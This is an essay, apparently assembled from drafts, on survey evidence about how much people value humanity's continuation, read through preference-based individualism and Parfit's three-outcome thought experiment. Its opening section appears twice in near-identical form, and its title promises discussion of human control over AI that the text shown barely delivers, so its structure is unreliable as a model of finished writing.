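# How much people care about humanity's long-term future and human control over AI: the survey evidence

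## What must surveys show if only individual preferences count?

Polling firms, psychologists and economists have surveyed the public about humanity's long-term future. Their questions include whether human extinction would be bad, how much effort a society should put into preventing it, and whether people should keep control over artificial intelligence as it grows more capable. The answers matter to politicians. They also matter to a dispute in moral philosophy, because on some views the importance of humanity's future depends largely on how much people care about it.

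### Preference-based individualism

Many philosophers think extinction would be terrible because of all the happy people who would never live. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that others deny that adding happy people makes the world better, but still hope that humanity carries on. Jonathan Bennett, one of these philosophers, took what he called a "pro-humanity stand" in 1978, partly because he found the human story exciting and incomplete. He regarded this stand as a personal preference, not based on any principle.

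A personal preference of that kind counts under preference-based individualism, the view that only what happens to individuals matters, and that having a preference satisfied is something that happens to a person even if they never learn of it. On this view, someone who wants humanity to flourish is worse off if it doesn't, much as someone who wants loyal friends is worse off if they betray him behind his back. This doesn't require humanity to have interests of its own, as if it were an extra person. Knutzen's analogy is a relay runner, who can want her team to win without thinking that the team has any value beyond that of its members.

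Oddly, the view implies that if a woman dies in 2060 and humanity dies out in 2300, the extinction makes her life worse. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gave an argument that supports this. He imagined a parent in exile whose children's lives go badly because of mistakes in how he raised them, though he never finds out. Parfit argued that anyone who counts this as bad for the parent must also do so if the children's troubles begin after his death, since death only guarantees that he will never know. Critics ask when the harm takes place. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the problem, before death it is hard to see what the harm consists in, and after death it is hard to see who suffers it. The best answer is probably that the later event makes it true of the whole life that one of the person's main hopes failed.

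Parfit would not have gone as far as preference-based individualism, however. In his example, I meet a sick stranger, strongly want him to recover, and never hear of him again. The stranger does recover, but Parfit found it implausible that this makes my life go better. He preferred to count only desires about one's own life. That restriction would include the exiled parent's desire, and perhaps that of a scientist who gave her career to preventing pandemics, but it would exclude the hopes of nearly everyone who merely wants humanity to do well. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) lists the desire that people centuries from now flourish as a standard example of a "remote" desire, one whose object seems too far from a person's life to affect how well that life goes.

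A defender of the view can follow Mark Lukas, whose position Yu discusses, and accept the conclusion about the stranger. Lukas holds that remote desires count but seem not to, because they are few and usually weak, so satisfying one brings a benefit too small to notice. Yu finds this insufficient because we can imagine a man who forms a strong desire about every stranger he meets. Yu adds that people usually also want to know whether they got what they wanted. In Parfit's story, that desire goes unsatisfied. I think the conclusion about the stranger counts against preference-based individualism, but not enough to reject it.

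## What must surveys show if only individual preferences count?

Polling firms, psychologists and economists have surveyed the public about humanity's long-term future. They have asked whether human extinction would be bad, how much effort a society should put into preventing it, and whether people should keep control over artificial intelligence as it grows more capable. The answers matter to politicians. They also bear on a dispute in moral philosophy, because on some views the importance of humanity's future depends largely on how much people care about it.

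### Preference-based individualism

Many philosophers think extinction would be terrible because of all the happy people who would never live. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that others hope humanity carries on even though they deny that adding happy people makes the world better. One of them, Jonathan Bennett, took what he called a "pro-humanity stand" in 1978, partly because the human story struck him as exciting and incomplete. He regarded this stand as a personal preference with no principle behind it.

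A personal preference of that kind counts under preference-based individualism, the view that only what happens to individuals matters and that getting what you prefer is something that happens to you, even if you never learn of it. On this view, someone who wants humanity to flourish is worse off if it doesn't, much as someone who wants loyal friends is worse off if they betray him behind his back. This doesn't require humanity to be an extra person with interests of its own. Knutzen compares a relay race, in which a runner can want her team to win without thinking that the team has any value beyond that of its members.

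Oddly, the view implies that if a woman dies in 2060 and humanity dies out in 2300, the extinction makes her life worse. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, helps make sense of this by imagining a parent in exile whose children's lives go badly because of mistakes in how he raised them, though he never finds out. Parfit argued that anyone who thinks this is bad for the parent must also think so if the children's troubles begin after he dies, since his death only guarantees that he will never know. Critics ask when the harm occurs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the problem, it is hard to see what the harm consists in before death, or who suffers it afterward. The best answer is probably that the later event makes it true of the person's whole life that one of their main hopes failed.

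Parfit himself rejected the idea that every desire counts. Suppose a man meets a sick stranger, strongly wants him to recover, and never hears of him again. The stranger later recovers. Parfit found it implausible that this makes the man's life go better, and thought a theory that counts only desires about one's own life was more plausible. That restriction would count the desires of the exiled parent, and perhaps those of a scientist who gave her career to preventing pandemics, but it would exclude those of nearly everyone who merely hopes that humanity will do well. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) gives the desire that people centuries from now flourish as an example of a "remote" desire, one whose object seems too far from a person's life to affect how well that life goes.

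A defender of the view can follow the philosopher Mark Lukas, whose position Yu discusses, and accept the conclusion about the stranger. According to Lukas, remote desires count but seem not to, because they are few and usually weak, and satisfying one brings a benefit too small to notice. Yu finds this insufficient, since we can imagine a man who forms a strong desire about every stranger he meets, and adds that people usually also want to know whether their desires have come true. In Parfit's story, that further desire goes unsatisfied. Accepting the conclusion still counts against the view, and it makes the strength of people's remote desires important. If Lukas is right that these desires are usually weak, humanity's fate adds little to how well any one person's life goes.

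Suppose people gradually stop having children and the last of them live long, comfortable lives. Preference-based individualism would give no reason to call this a loss if nobody had ever minded the prospect, but the loss could be enormous if billions of people had badly wanted humanity to continue. How many people have such preferences is a factual question that philosophy can't answer, though philosophers still have to decide which preferences count and how to add them up.

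Surveys must show how many people hold the preference, how strongly they hold it compared with the other things they want, and whether it persists over time and after further thought. They must also identify exactly what people want, because wanting the species to survive differs from wanting civilization to advance or wanting humans to stay in charge. One of Parfit's examples shows why persistence matters. A drug gives an addict an intense desire for another dose every morning, and a free supply always satisfies it. Satisfying all these desires doesn't make the addict's life better, and Parfit concluded that a person's preferences about life as a whole are a better guide to how well it goes than the sum of their satisfied desires. A wish about humanity that exists only while a pollster is asking about it also seems to deserve little weight.

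### What one answer can mean

Suppose Ruth, a 61-year-old with two grown sons, ticks "strongly agree" beside the survey statement "I want extinction prevented". What does she want?

Ruth may be afraid of dying in a nuclear war next spring. If so, she should object less strongly when the pollster moves the extinction to the year 2400. The same is true if she is thinking of her sons, at least if she has no strong feelings about descendants she will never meet. Or she may sympathize with the billions of victims dying in fear. Then she should be far less troubled by an extinction in which people stop having children and nobody dies early. But suppose the pollster describes an extinction centuries away, with no killing and no suffering, and Ruth still very much wants it not to happen. Then she is expressing concern for humanity, which is a preference about what happens to humanity beyond the wish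 that she and her family survive.

Real people will have several of these motives at once and may not know how much each one contributes. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) separates the possible objections in a similar way. Extinction would bring pain or death to existing people, involve psychological traumas, prevent millions of births, and end rational life and civilization. Finneron-Burns argues that under contractualism, which judges acts by whether the people they affect could reasonably object, only the pain, the deaths and the traumas are admissible reasons. Ruth's fear, her love for her sons and her sympathy with victims all belong with these admissible reasons.

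These are legitimate preferences, and a preference-based individualist will count them. But they concern the fates of particular people, whose deaths already count against a catastrophe on almost any moral view. The same preferences would count nearly as heavily against a disaster that killed eight billion people and left a few thousand survivors to rebuild, so they give no reason to mind the end of humanity as such. Anyone who claims that humanity's continuation matters because individuals want it has to find people who want humanity itself to continue, so a poll in which 95% of respondents gave Ruth's answer would settle very little.

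### Personal and external preferences

Some theorists would not count Ruth's concern for humanity even after establishing that she has it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences in his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. As BLTC Research's *Preference* page summarizes it, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin thought that a calculation that treats people as equals should ignore external preferences because they lead to double counting.

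Suppose a council has one flat to give away. Ahmed and Beth want it equally, but five neighbours like Beth and would be pleased to see her get it. If the council counts the neighbours' wishes, Beth wins because she is popular. Her claim is in effect counted six times and Ahmed's once. It would be worse if the neighbours favoured Beth simply because they disliked people of Ahmed's race. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, also wanted to leave all external preferences out of the social utility function, the total that a utilitarian policy maker tries to increase.

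Unlike the neighbours, Ruth isn't asking anyone to favour one claimant over another. In the quiet extinction, there may also be no claim for her wish to duplicate. If a theory gives no weight to people who will never exist, it leaves out their interest in being born, so counting Ruth's preference doesn't count that interest twice. But many theorists also count the interests of possible future people. They would be adding Ruth's wish that those people flourish to the people's own stake in flourishing, and Dworkin's complaint would apply again.

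Dworkin's later work gives more support for counting Ruth's preference than his 1977 distinction suggests. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) described "impersonal" preferences, which concern things other than anyone's life or situation. His example is Charles, who hopes that no species will ever become extinct, simply because he believes the world goes worse when one does. Charles is devastated when the government builds a dam that wipes out a small fish, the snail darter. Dworkin denied that equality requires the government to compensate him, but allowed that officials should arguably consider his disappointment, perhaps weighted by its intensity, when they decide whether to build the dam. A preference-based individualist wants roughly the same for Ruth, but would also count frustrated preferences even when nobody lives to feel the disappointment.

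Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, made a blunter reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books about one of Dworkin's essays. Arguments for welfare programmes and charity, he wrote, must depend on external preferences, so a rule against counting them would undermine generosity along with bigotry. This goes too far, because poor people want the money for themselves, and that personal preference may be enough to justify giving it to them. The quiet extinction is the case that does depend on whether external preferences count, since nobody's personal situation suffers in it. Survey results cannot decide whether those preferences count, and readers who side with Harsanyi should give the results less weight.

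### Raw and informed preferences

Another dispute is whether preferences based on mistakes should count. Harsanyi described a man, Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than medicine A. Ron's actual, or raw, preference is for B. His informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi thought that ethics should go by informed preferences, because satisfying raw ones may not benefit a person. He also wanted to discard spurious preferences, including those that people talk themselves into because of fashion.

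Both corrections are relevant to Ruth. She may never have considered that humanity could end without anyone dying young, or she may agree with the pollster because agreeing seems the decent thing to do. Nobody can observe an informed preference, but Harsanyi suggested inferring it from a person's other preferences, or from what knowledgeable people want. Survey researchers can do something similar by giving respondents facts or arguments and seeing whether their answers change, though a paragraph of text provides only a small part of the relevant information.

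Harsanyi also supposed, in a note, that a sensible person will give desires about the distant future very low priority, and even lower priority once well informed. He offered no data for this. If he was right, a preference-based view has only weak preferences about the distant future to count, even if it admits every kind of preference.

### How surveys measure preferences

The first thing to check about any poll is how its respondents were recruited. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population, such as by picking home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers recruited online, and the pollster weights their answers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. In 2021 the American research organization Pew gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each type, 29,937 adults in all, and stated its finding in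 the title of the resulting study, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Most of the people selected at random may decline to answer, however, and OPRE (2024), a US government research office, warns that low response rates can bring back the bias that random selection removes.

Pollsters usually report a margin of error, which is how far a result could be off because of who happened to be sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many people. *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, says weighting can enlarge it substantially. The formula has no firm basis for opt-in panels, and it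 doesn't account for badly worded questions or people who refuse to take part. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, cites a finding that the total error of election polls between 1998 and 2014 was about twice what the reported margins implied, but cautions that this ratio does not apply to every kind of survey.

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems. A computer randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, called conditions. Half might read about extinction by war and half about extinction by falling birth rates. Because chance alone decides who reads what, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the versions. Ripberger explains in the lecture notes *Sampling II* that such effects often hold across different kinds of sample, even where an opt-in panel gets the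 plain percentages wrong. Experiments also reveal wording effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks about.

The answer format also matters. Ruth can agree that extinction should be prevented without giving anything up, and she could agree just as readily that potholes should be fixed. A forced choice between, say, more money for preventing extinction and more money for roads shows which she ranks higher. It doesn't show by how much, and even someone who has never thought about the matter has to choose.

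Researchers often measure the strength of a preference with a rating from 1 to 7. This creates a serious problem for preference-based individualism, because adding up preferences requires a common unit and a seven-point rating has none. If 60 people want a new road and each rate its importance at 5, while 40 want the money spent on preventing extinction and each rate that at 6, the road wins by 300 to 240. But the numbers are only labels for seven boxes in order. If the boxes were labelled 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 instead, the same answers would make extinction prevention win by 1,280 to 960. Nothing in the answers favours one set of labels over the other. One person's 6 also may not represent the same strength of desire as another person's 6.

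Harsanyi believed that people can make rough comparisons of this sort by imagining themselves with one another's position and attitudes, while Dworkin expected that comparisons of welfare would often have no determinate answer. Economists try to find a common unit by asking what people would pay, which also helps them separate out what a person would spend on her own safety. But a hundred dollars is a much bigger sacrifice for Ruth than for a millionaire, so people who would pay the same amount may not want something equally strongly.

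## How many people think human extinction would be bad?

In the few small surveys where researchers have asked directly, between two-thirds and four-fifths of respondents said that human extinction would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether it would be "bad" or "not bad", and 143 (78%) chose "bad".

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether human extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad, or neither. In their latest survey, they specified that no human being would ever live again.

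| Sample | Respondents | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, March 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The difference between the Chinese and American answers is too small to be reliable with samples of this size. Thirteen Chinese respondents (9.1%) and 12 Americans in 2022 (6.5%) said "good".

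### The effect of a third answer

The share of people answering "bad" was about 10 to 12 percentage points lower in Coleman and colleagues' American samples than in the 2019 study. If the third answer had only split the "not bad" group into people who were indifferent and people who approved, the share answering "bad" would have stayed near 78%. The drop is probably real, but only by a small margin, since chance alone could produce a gap of 8 or 9 points in samples this small.

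The most likely explanation is that some people who lean weakly towards "bad" choose a middle answer when there is one. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a popular article about the 2019 studies, the researchers warned that views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about it. People also often have no opinion on related questions. In YouGov's *Extinction* (2022), an online poll of 1,000 American adults, 31% chose "not sure" when asked how long humans would take to die out. Coleman and colleagues did not offer "not sure", so some people who chose "neither good nor bad" may have meant that they didn't know.

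After the three-way question in their 2024 survey, the same 251 people rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). In the first question, 166 had called it bad, but 185 now gave a rating above the midpoint. So at least 19 of the 85 people who had not called extinction bad rated it that high. Evidently, some of those who answered "neither" do think extinction would be bad.

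This evidence doesn't prove that the third answer caused the whole drop, because the respondents were different people and a pandemic came between the two studies. Researchers could cheaply measure the third answer's effect by randomly offering half the respondents two answers and the other half three.

### How bad, on a scale of 1 to 7

The average rating in the 2024 survey was 5.56. Schubert and colleagues found almost the same average, 5.61, in 2019, but their scale ran from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad". A person could be certain that extinction would be bad and still think it only moderately bad, so the 2019 ratings measure confidence more than strength of feeling. The 2024 scale is better for judging strength, though it still lacks a common unit.

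Respondents also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the average, was 2.11 in 2019 and 1.71 in 2024. With averages this high, the answers could spread that widely only if some respondents chose ratings below the midpoint. Neither scale had an option for welcoming extinction, so someone who thought it would be wonderful could only choose 1, the same rating as people who didn't care either way.

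### Why respondents think extinction would be bad

Coleman and colleagues asked their 2022 American respondents to rate the strength of various reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Respondents most strongly endorsed the reasons that all human progress would be lost, that humanity would fail in its duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would be in pain. Only the last reason would pass the contractualist test that Finneron-Burns applied, since the other two don't concern what existing people would suffer.

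A preference-based individualist can count all three, but should be most interested in the loss of progress, because someone who minds that loss seems to have the concern for humanity that Ruth's "strongly agree" could not show. But the respondents were choosing from a list, and a person who would never have mentioned human progress unprompted may still rate it highly because it sounds like a good reason.

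The duty to future generations is harder to interpret, because if humanity died out next year, there would be no later generations whom anyone had failed to protect. Respondents may have meant that people owe it to their possible descendants to let them exist, or that each generation holds the world in trust and has no right to be the last. They may also have been thinking of today's children.

Respondents in the 2024 survey split about equally on whether extinction would be sudden or gradual, but most pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused a great deal of suffering. This makes the 66% hard to use as a measure of concern for humanity, because within a 100-year time frame many of the victims would be the respondents' own children and grandchildren, if not the respondents themselves.

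Coleman and colleagues therefore also asked about painful and painless extinction separately. Respondents thought the painful kind was worse, but on average they still thought the painless kind was bad. So sympathy with people in pain can't be the only motive, though it may still be a large one. A painless catastrophe can still kill eight billion people who would rather have gone on living, so it differs from the quiet extinction that would test Ruth, in which nobody dies early.

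Schubert and colleagues also found that the better respondents thought the future would be if humanity survived, the worse they thought extinction would be. The correlation was 0.51, which is strong for two survey answers, on a measure where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, respondents expected a future about as good as the present. Generally optimistic people also thought extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.32. Correlations can't establish which attitude produces the other, but many people's wish for humanity to continue may well depend on how good they expect the future to be. If so, Harsanyi's distinction between raw and informed preferences applies directly. Someone who doesn't mind extinction because they wrongly expect centuries of misery would mind it if they knew better, and correcting an overly optimistic forecast would have the opposite effect.

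Respondents in the same study also rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a question close to the philosophical dispute about adding happy people. The average rating was 4.45, near the middle of the seven-point scale. Those who thought the world does get better were more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22. Apparently many people oppose extinction without being sure that extra happy lives improve the world. Jonathan Bennett's "pro-humanity stand" may be fairly ordinary outside philosophy, even if few people would put it his way.

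### The indifferent and the approving

Across Coleman and colleagues' three samples, 393 people said that extinction would be bad, 144 said it would be neither good nor bad, and 42 said it would be good. Under preference-based individualism, we can't dismiss the last two groups. If Ruth is worse off when humanity ends because she wanted it to continue, then someone who wants humanity to end is worse off when it continues.

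Indifferent respondents are easier to account for, because extinction frustrates no preference of theirs about humanity and so they add nothing to either side of the count. They would presumably object to being killed, but that objection belongs with the other reasons against killing people. Treating all 579 respondents as having a stake in humanity's continuation would overstate the number who do by at least a quarter.

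The 42 people who said extinction would be "good" count against humanity's continuation. If every preference had equal weight, the majority would win by about nine to one. The minority would outweigh the majority only if its members cared, on average, more than nine times as much as the people who said "bad". That seems unlikely, but neither rating scale could have detected it, because neither measured approval.

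Some of the 42 may not have meant their answer. If one respondent in ten clicked at random, a third of those clicks would land on "good". They would make up 3.3% of all answers, or about half of the "good" answers in the 2022 American sample. Careless clicking distorts small groups far more than large ones. Coleman and colleagues removed 13 people from that sample and 59 from the Chinese one for failing an attention check. In 2024 they removed only people who hadn't finished the survey.

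Others who said "good" no doubt meant it. They might think that humans do more harm to animals than they are worth, or that a world without people would at least have no human suffering. A theorist might want to discard such views as ill-informed, or as hostile, like a racist neighbour's wishes about a council flat. Either reason for excluding views may be legitimate, but the theorist would have to apply it to the majority as well. Many of the people who said "bad" have probably thought about the matter no longer than those who said "good". Excluding all external preferences, as Harsanyi did, would exclude both groups' views about humanity's fate.

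### Expecting the end of the world

Religious belief could be another reason for not minding human extinction. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque 2016), an article on the news site PsyPost, summarizes five psychological studies, and its headline gives their main finding. Someone who believes that the dead live on may not see everyone's death as the end of humanity.

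The most detailed research on such beliefs is *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. The questionnaire covers respondents' beliefs about how soon the world will end, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much control they themselves have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

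*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of these respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief in a divine cause and tended to see the end more positively, as a necessary step towards something better. Nonreligious respondents scored very low on both.

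These believers should not be counted among the people who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good. Billet explained in an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. A believer who looks forward to a restored Earth for the righteous expects people to live on it. YouGov's 2022 poll supports this reading, since only 7% of its American respondents thought humans would die out within 100 years, while 28.9% of Billet and colleagues' respondents said the world would end in their own lifetimes. The samples differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

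People who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures against global risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. They don't necessarily care less about humanity. Some may think God's plan is good, and others may think nobody can stop it. Only the first group has a preference that counts against prevention, and the questionnaire's item on divine causes doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

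The respondents who saw the end as good are more puzzling, because they tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures more. Petrova notes that the researchers found this result strange too. The measures, as Felton quotes them from the paper, included martial law and overthrowing the government as well as spending 10% of American GDP, and people who look forward to a great upheaval may like some of these for their own sake. Those who thought the end was near also supported extreme measures more than others did, so people can expect the end of the world and still want to prevent it.

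### The lack of national data

Coleman and colleagues recruited their respondents through the online platforms Prolific and Lucid, so none of the percentages for "good", "bad" and "neither" comes from a probability sample. The average age was 39 in the first American sample, 36 in the second and 35 in the Chinese one, so older people were probably underrepresented, at least in the United States. A sample's religious make-up could also affect the results if evangelicals and Muslims tend to answer differently from everyone else. Results from only the United States and China are weak evidence about the rest of the world.

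Large pollsters have asked related questions but haven't published an answer to this one. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) report what 1,747 British adults thought about when humans might die out, what might cause it, and whether the government should have a contingency plan for an alien invasion (15% said it should), but not whether they thought extinction would be bad. In YouGov's American poll that year, 74% supported scientists trying to prevent the extinction of animal species and 39% would bring back the dodo, but the only published question about human extinction was when it might happen. YouGov later asked Americans how concerned they were about humanity ending. Concern is more relevant to a preference-based view, but it depends on both how bad people think an event would be and how likely they think it is, so someone who would hate humanity to end may be unconcerned because she thinks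 it won't.

Pew Research Center (2022) used a probability sample and found that about four in ten American adults believe humanity is living in the end times. This also measures what people believe will happen, not what they want to happen.

A project at the Oregon Research Institute (ORI) could supply the missing figures. ORI's *The End of the World* describes plans for nationally representative surveys and experiments on human extinction and catastrophes that might lead to it, along with focus groups and interviews. The researchers start from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even favour it. The National Science Foundation is funding the work, which began in May 2025 and runs until April 2028.

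## Do people mind losing the future, or mainly the deaths?

When people are surveyed about extinction, most picture a catastrophe that kills everyone, so their answers can't show how much they mind losing the future. A thought experiment from the 1980s helps separate that loss from the deaths.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

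- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst, but he asked whether the difference between the first two outcomes is greater than the difference between the last two. He believed most people would say it is. He thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because civilization began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If that whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up less than a second.

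In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. Anyone who counts only the victims has to conclude that the smaller war does nearly all the harm. Someone who thinks the last 80 million deaths matter more than the first 7.92 billion must care enormously about something besides the victims. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would prevent so much happiness. He also expected people to agree if they care little about total happiness but a lot about future achievements in science, art and social justice.

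Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, names the positions in this dispute. "Equivalence views" hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, while "further-loss views" count the absence of humanity afterwards as an additional loss. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, points out that people who accept a further loss can still disagree hugely about its size. Someone who thinks the further loss is moderate would side with Parfit's majority.

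### How the experimenters tested it

Schubert and colleagues adapted the thought experiment into a survey question. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because the pleasant associations of "peace" could have influenced the answers. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe because they weren't interested in nuclear war in particular. And they lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make it more believable that the survivors could rebuild.

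The lower death toll also made it easier for respondents to find extinction uniquely bad, which means judging that going from near-extinction to extinction is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Let *D* be how bad it would be for everyone alive to die, and *F* how bad it would be to lose humanity's future as well. Assume that every death counts equally and that humanity fully recovers from near-extinction. Then killing 80% of people costs 0.8*D*, and killing the rest costs a further 0.2*D* + *F*. Extinction is uniquely bad only if

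0.2*D* + *F* > 0.8*D*, which means *F* > 0.6*D*.

Suppose 8 billion people are alive and each death counts equally. For the difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying to be greater than the difference between no one dying and 80% dying, losing the future has to be worse than 4.8 billion deaths. With Parfit's 99% in place of 80%, it would have to be worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

Either way, people have to value humanity's future extremely highly to be counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. Suppose Ruth thinks that losing humanity's future would be as bad as a billion deaths. Hardly anyone would call that indifference, but she would still choose the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead as the worse one, and the researchers would count her among the people who don't find extinction uniquely bad. A low percentage on this question therefore can't establish that few people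 care about humanity's future. At most, it means that few people think losing that future would be worse than billions of deaths.

The main experiment, Study 2a, had 1,251 British respondents from Prolific. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions of the question:

- **Control.** A catastrophe kills nobody, 80% of people, or everyone.
- **Zebras.** The same catastrophes strike the world's zebras.
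- **Sterilization.** The catastrophes kill nobody but leave 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- **Reminder.** The outcomes are the same as in the control version, but the researchers ask respondents to remember the long-term consequences. They explain that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survive, and would have no future if everyone died. The researchers call this the salience condition.
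- **Utopia.** If anyone survives, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness. If everyone dies, all human knowledge and culture disappears too.

Respondents first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked them as expected, with no catastrophe first and the 100% catastrophe last, then chose which difference was greater "in terms of badness". Study 2b repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. Study 2c gave only the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students, and Study 3 gave the same two versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk (which includes the risk of human extinction) as their most important cause. The table lists the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes as expected.

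| Version | British public (2a) | American public (2b) | Oxford students (2c) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50/213) | 19% (27/144) | 37% (24/65) | 86% (24/28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98/221) | 35% (55/159) | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% (97/208) | 29% (44/153) | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% (97/193) | 39% (58/147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165/215) | 67% (105/157) | 77% (63/82) | 95% (35/37) |

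Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. But their answers changed substantially when the researchers gave them a different version. Some of the published test statistics for the British sample don't match the counts, but the counts leave little doubt that answers to all four altered versions differed from those in the control.

### The people missing from the percentages

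The researchers asked which difference was greater only of respondents who had ranked the outcomes as expected, which excluded 44 of the 257 people in the British control group. Counting everyone assigned to each version lowers the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 19% in the control version (50/257), from 50% to 39% with the reminder (97/248), and from 77% to 67% in the utopia version (165/248).

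A clear majority still finds extinction uniquely bad when survival guarantees a utopia. But people no longer split evenly when reminded that extinction would leave humanity with no future. Roughly three in five of those given this reminder did not say that extinction was uniquely bad.

Dividing by everyone is also a fairer way to compare the versions, because random assignment makes the groups similar only while everybody stays in them. The share who went missing ranged from 10% in the zebra version to 22% with the reminder. Even if all 44 missing people in the control group would have found extinction uniquely bad, and none of those in the reminder group would have, the control group's share would be 37%, still below the reminder group's 39%. The same calculation for the American sample gives 29% for the control group and 33% for the reminder group. So the missing people can't explain the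 reminder's effect in either sample.

In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a conference talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into the unexpected rankings, because online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand. That seems reasonable for the public samples, but less so for the Oxford students. In the control version, 34 of 99 students gave an unexpected ranking, compared with 15 of 97 in the utopia version. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and careless clicking should be about equally common in both groups.

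Perhaps some students thought it would be worse for a fifth of humanity to survive among the ruins than for everyone to die at once. The utopia version removes that worry by guaranteeing a full recovery. If so, these students had considered the question and did not think extinction was uniquely bad. Counting everyone lowers the students' share in the control version from 37% to 24%, close to the British public's 19%.

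### Zebras and sterilization

Schubert and colleagues suspected that sympathy for the victims was keeping people from thinking about the future. To test this, they asked about the extinction of zebras instead of humans, expecting people to feel less for individual zebras but still care about the species. They chose zebras rather than pigs or dogs because losing zebras would hardly affect human life. As they had predicted, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was higher for zebras than for humans, by 21 percentage points in Britain and 16 in the United States.

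Another explanation is that people are used to thinking about wild animals as species. Conservation charities, for example, usually ask for money to save tigers as a species. Someone can want there to be zebras without feeling the same way about humanity, so the zebra result is weak evidence about concern for humanity.

Even when the question was about zebras, most respondents judged the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead to be the greater difference, and it seems unlikely that so many of them were moved by the deaths of individual zebras. Some may have compared 80% with the remaining 20% and chosen the larger number, because comparing two differences is an unusual task, especially for someone in a hurry. If many people did this, the percentages in every version understate how many find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a catastrophe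 that kills 50% of people, so that the two steps are the same size.

The sterilization version is more relevant to Ruth, because humanity ends in it without anybody dying early. Among British respondents, the share was twice as high as in the control version. Among Americans, it was only 10 points higher (29% against 19%), which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Sterilization may still have made a difference to Americans, since their answers are consistent with a true increase of anywhere from about zero to 20 points. After two experiments, it is still unclear whether removing the deaths has a large or small effect.

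Sterilization also harms people now alive. If 80% of people suddenly can't have children, billions lose something they badly wanted, which adds to the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction. If nobody can have children, there will also be no younger generation to grow food or staff hospitals when people now alive are old. A respondent who found total sterility uniquely bad might have been worried about her own old age. A better test would describe people who freely choose to have no children and machines that look after the last of them.

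### Did the reminder reveal a preference or create one?

The reminder roughly doubled the share of people in both countries who found extinction uniquely bad. It may have brought to mind a concern they already had, or it may have created the concern. The difference matters because a preference-based individualist has little reason to count a concern that lasts only as long as the survey.

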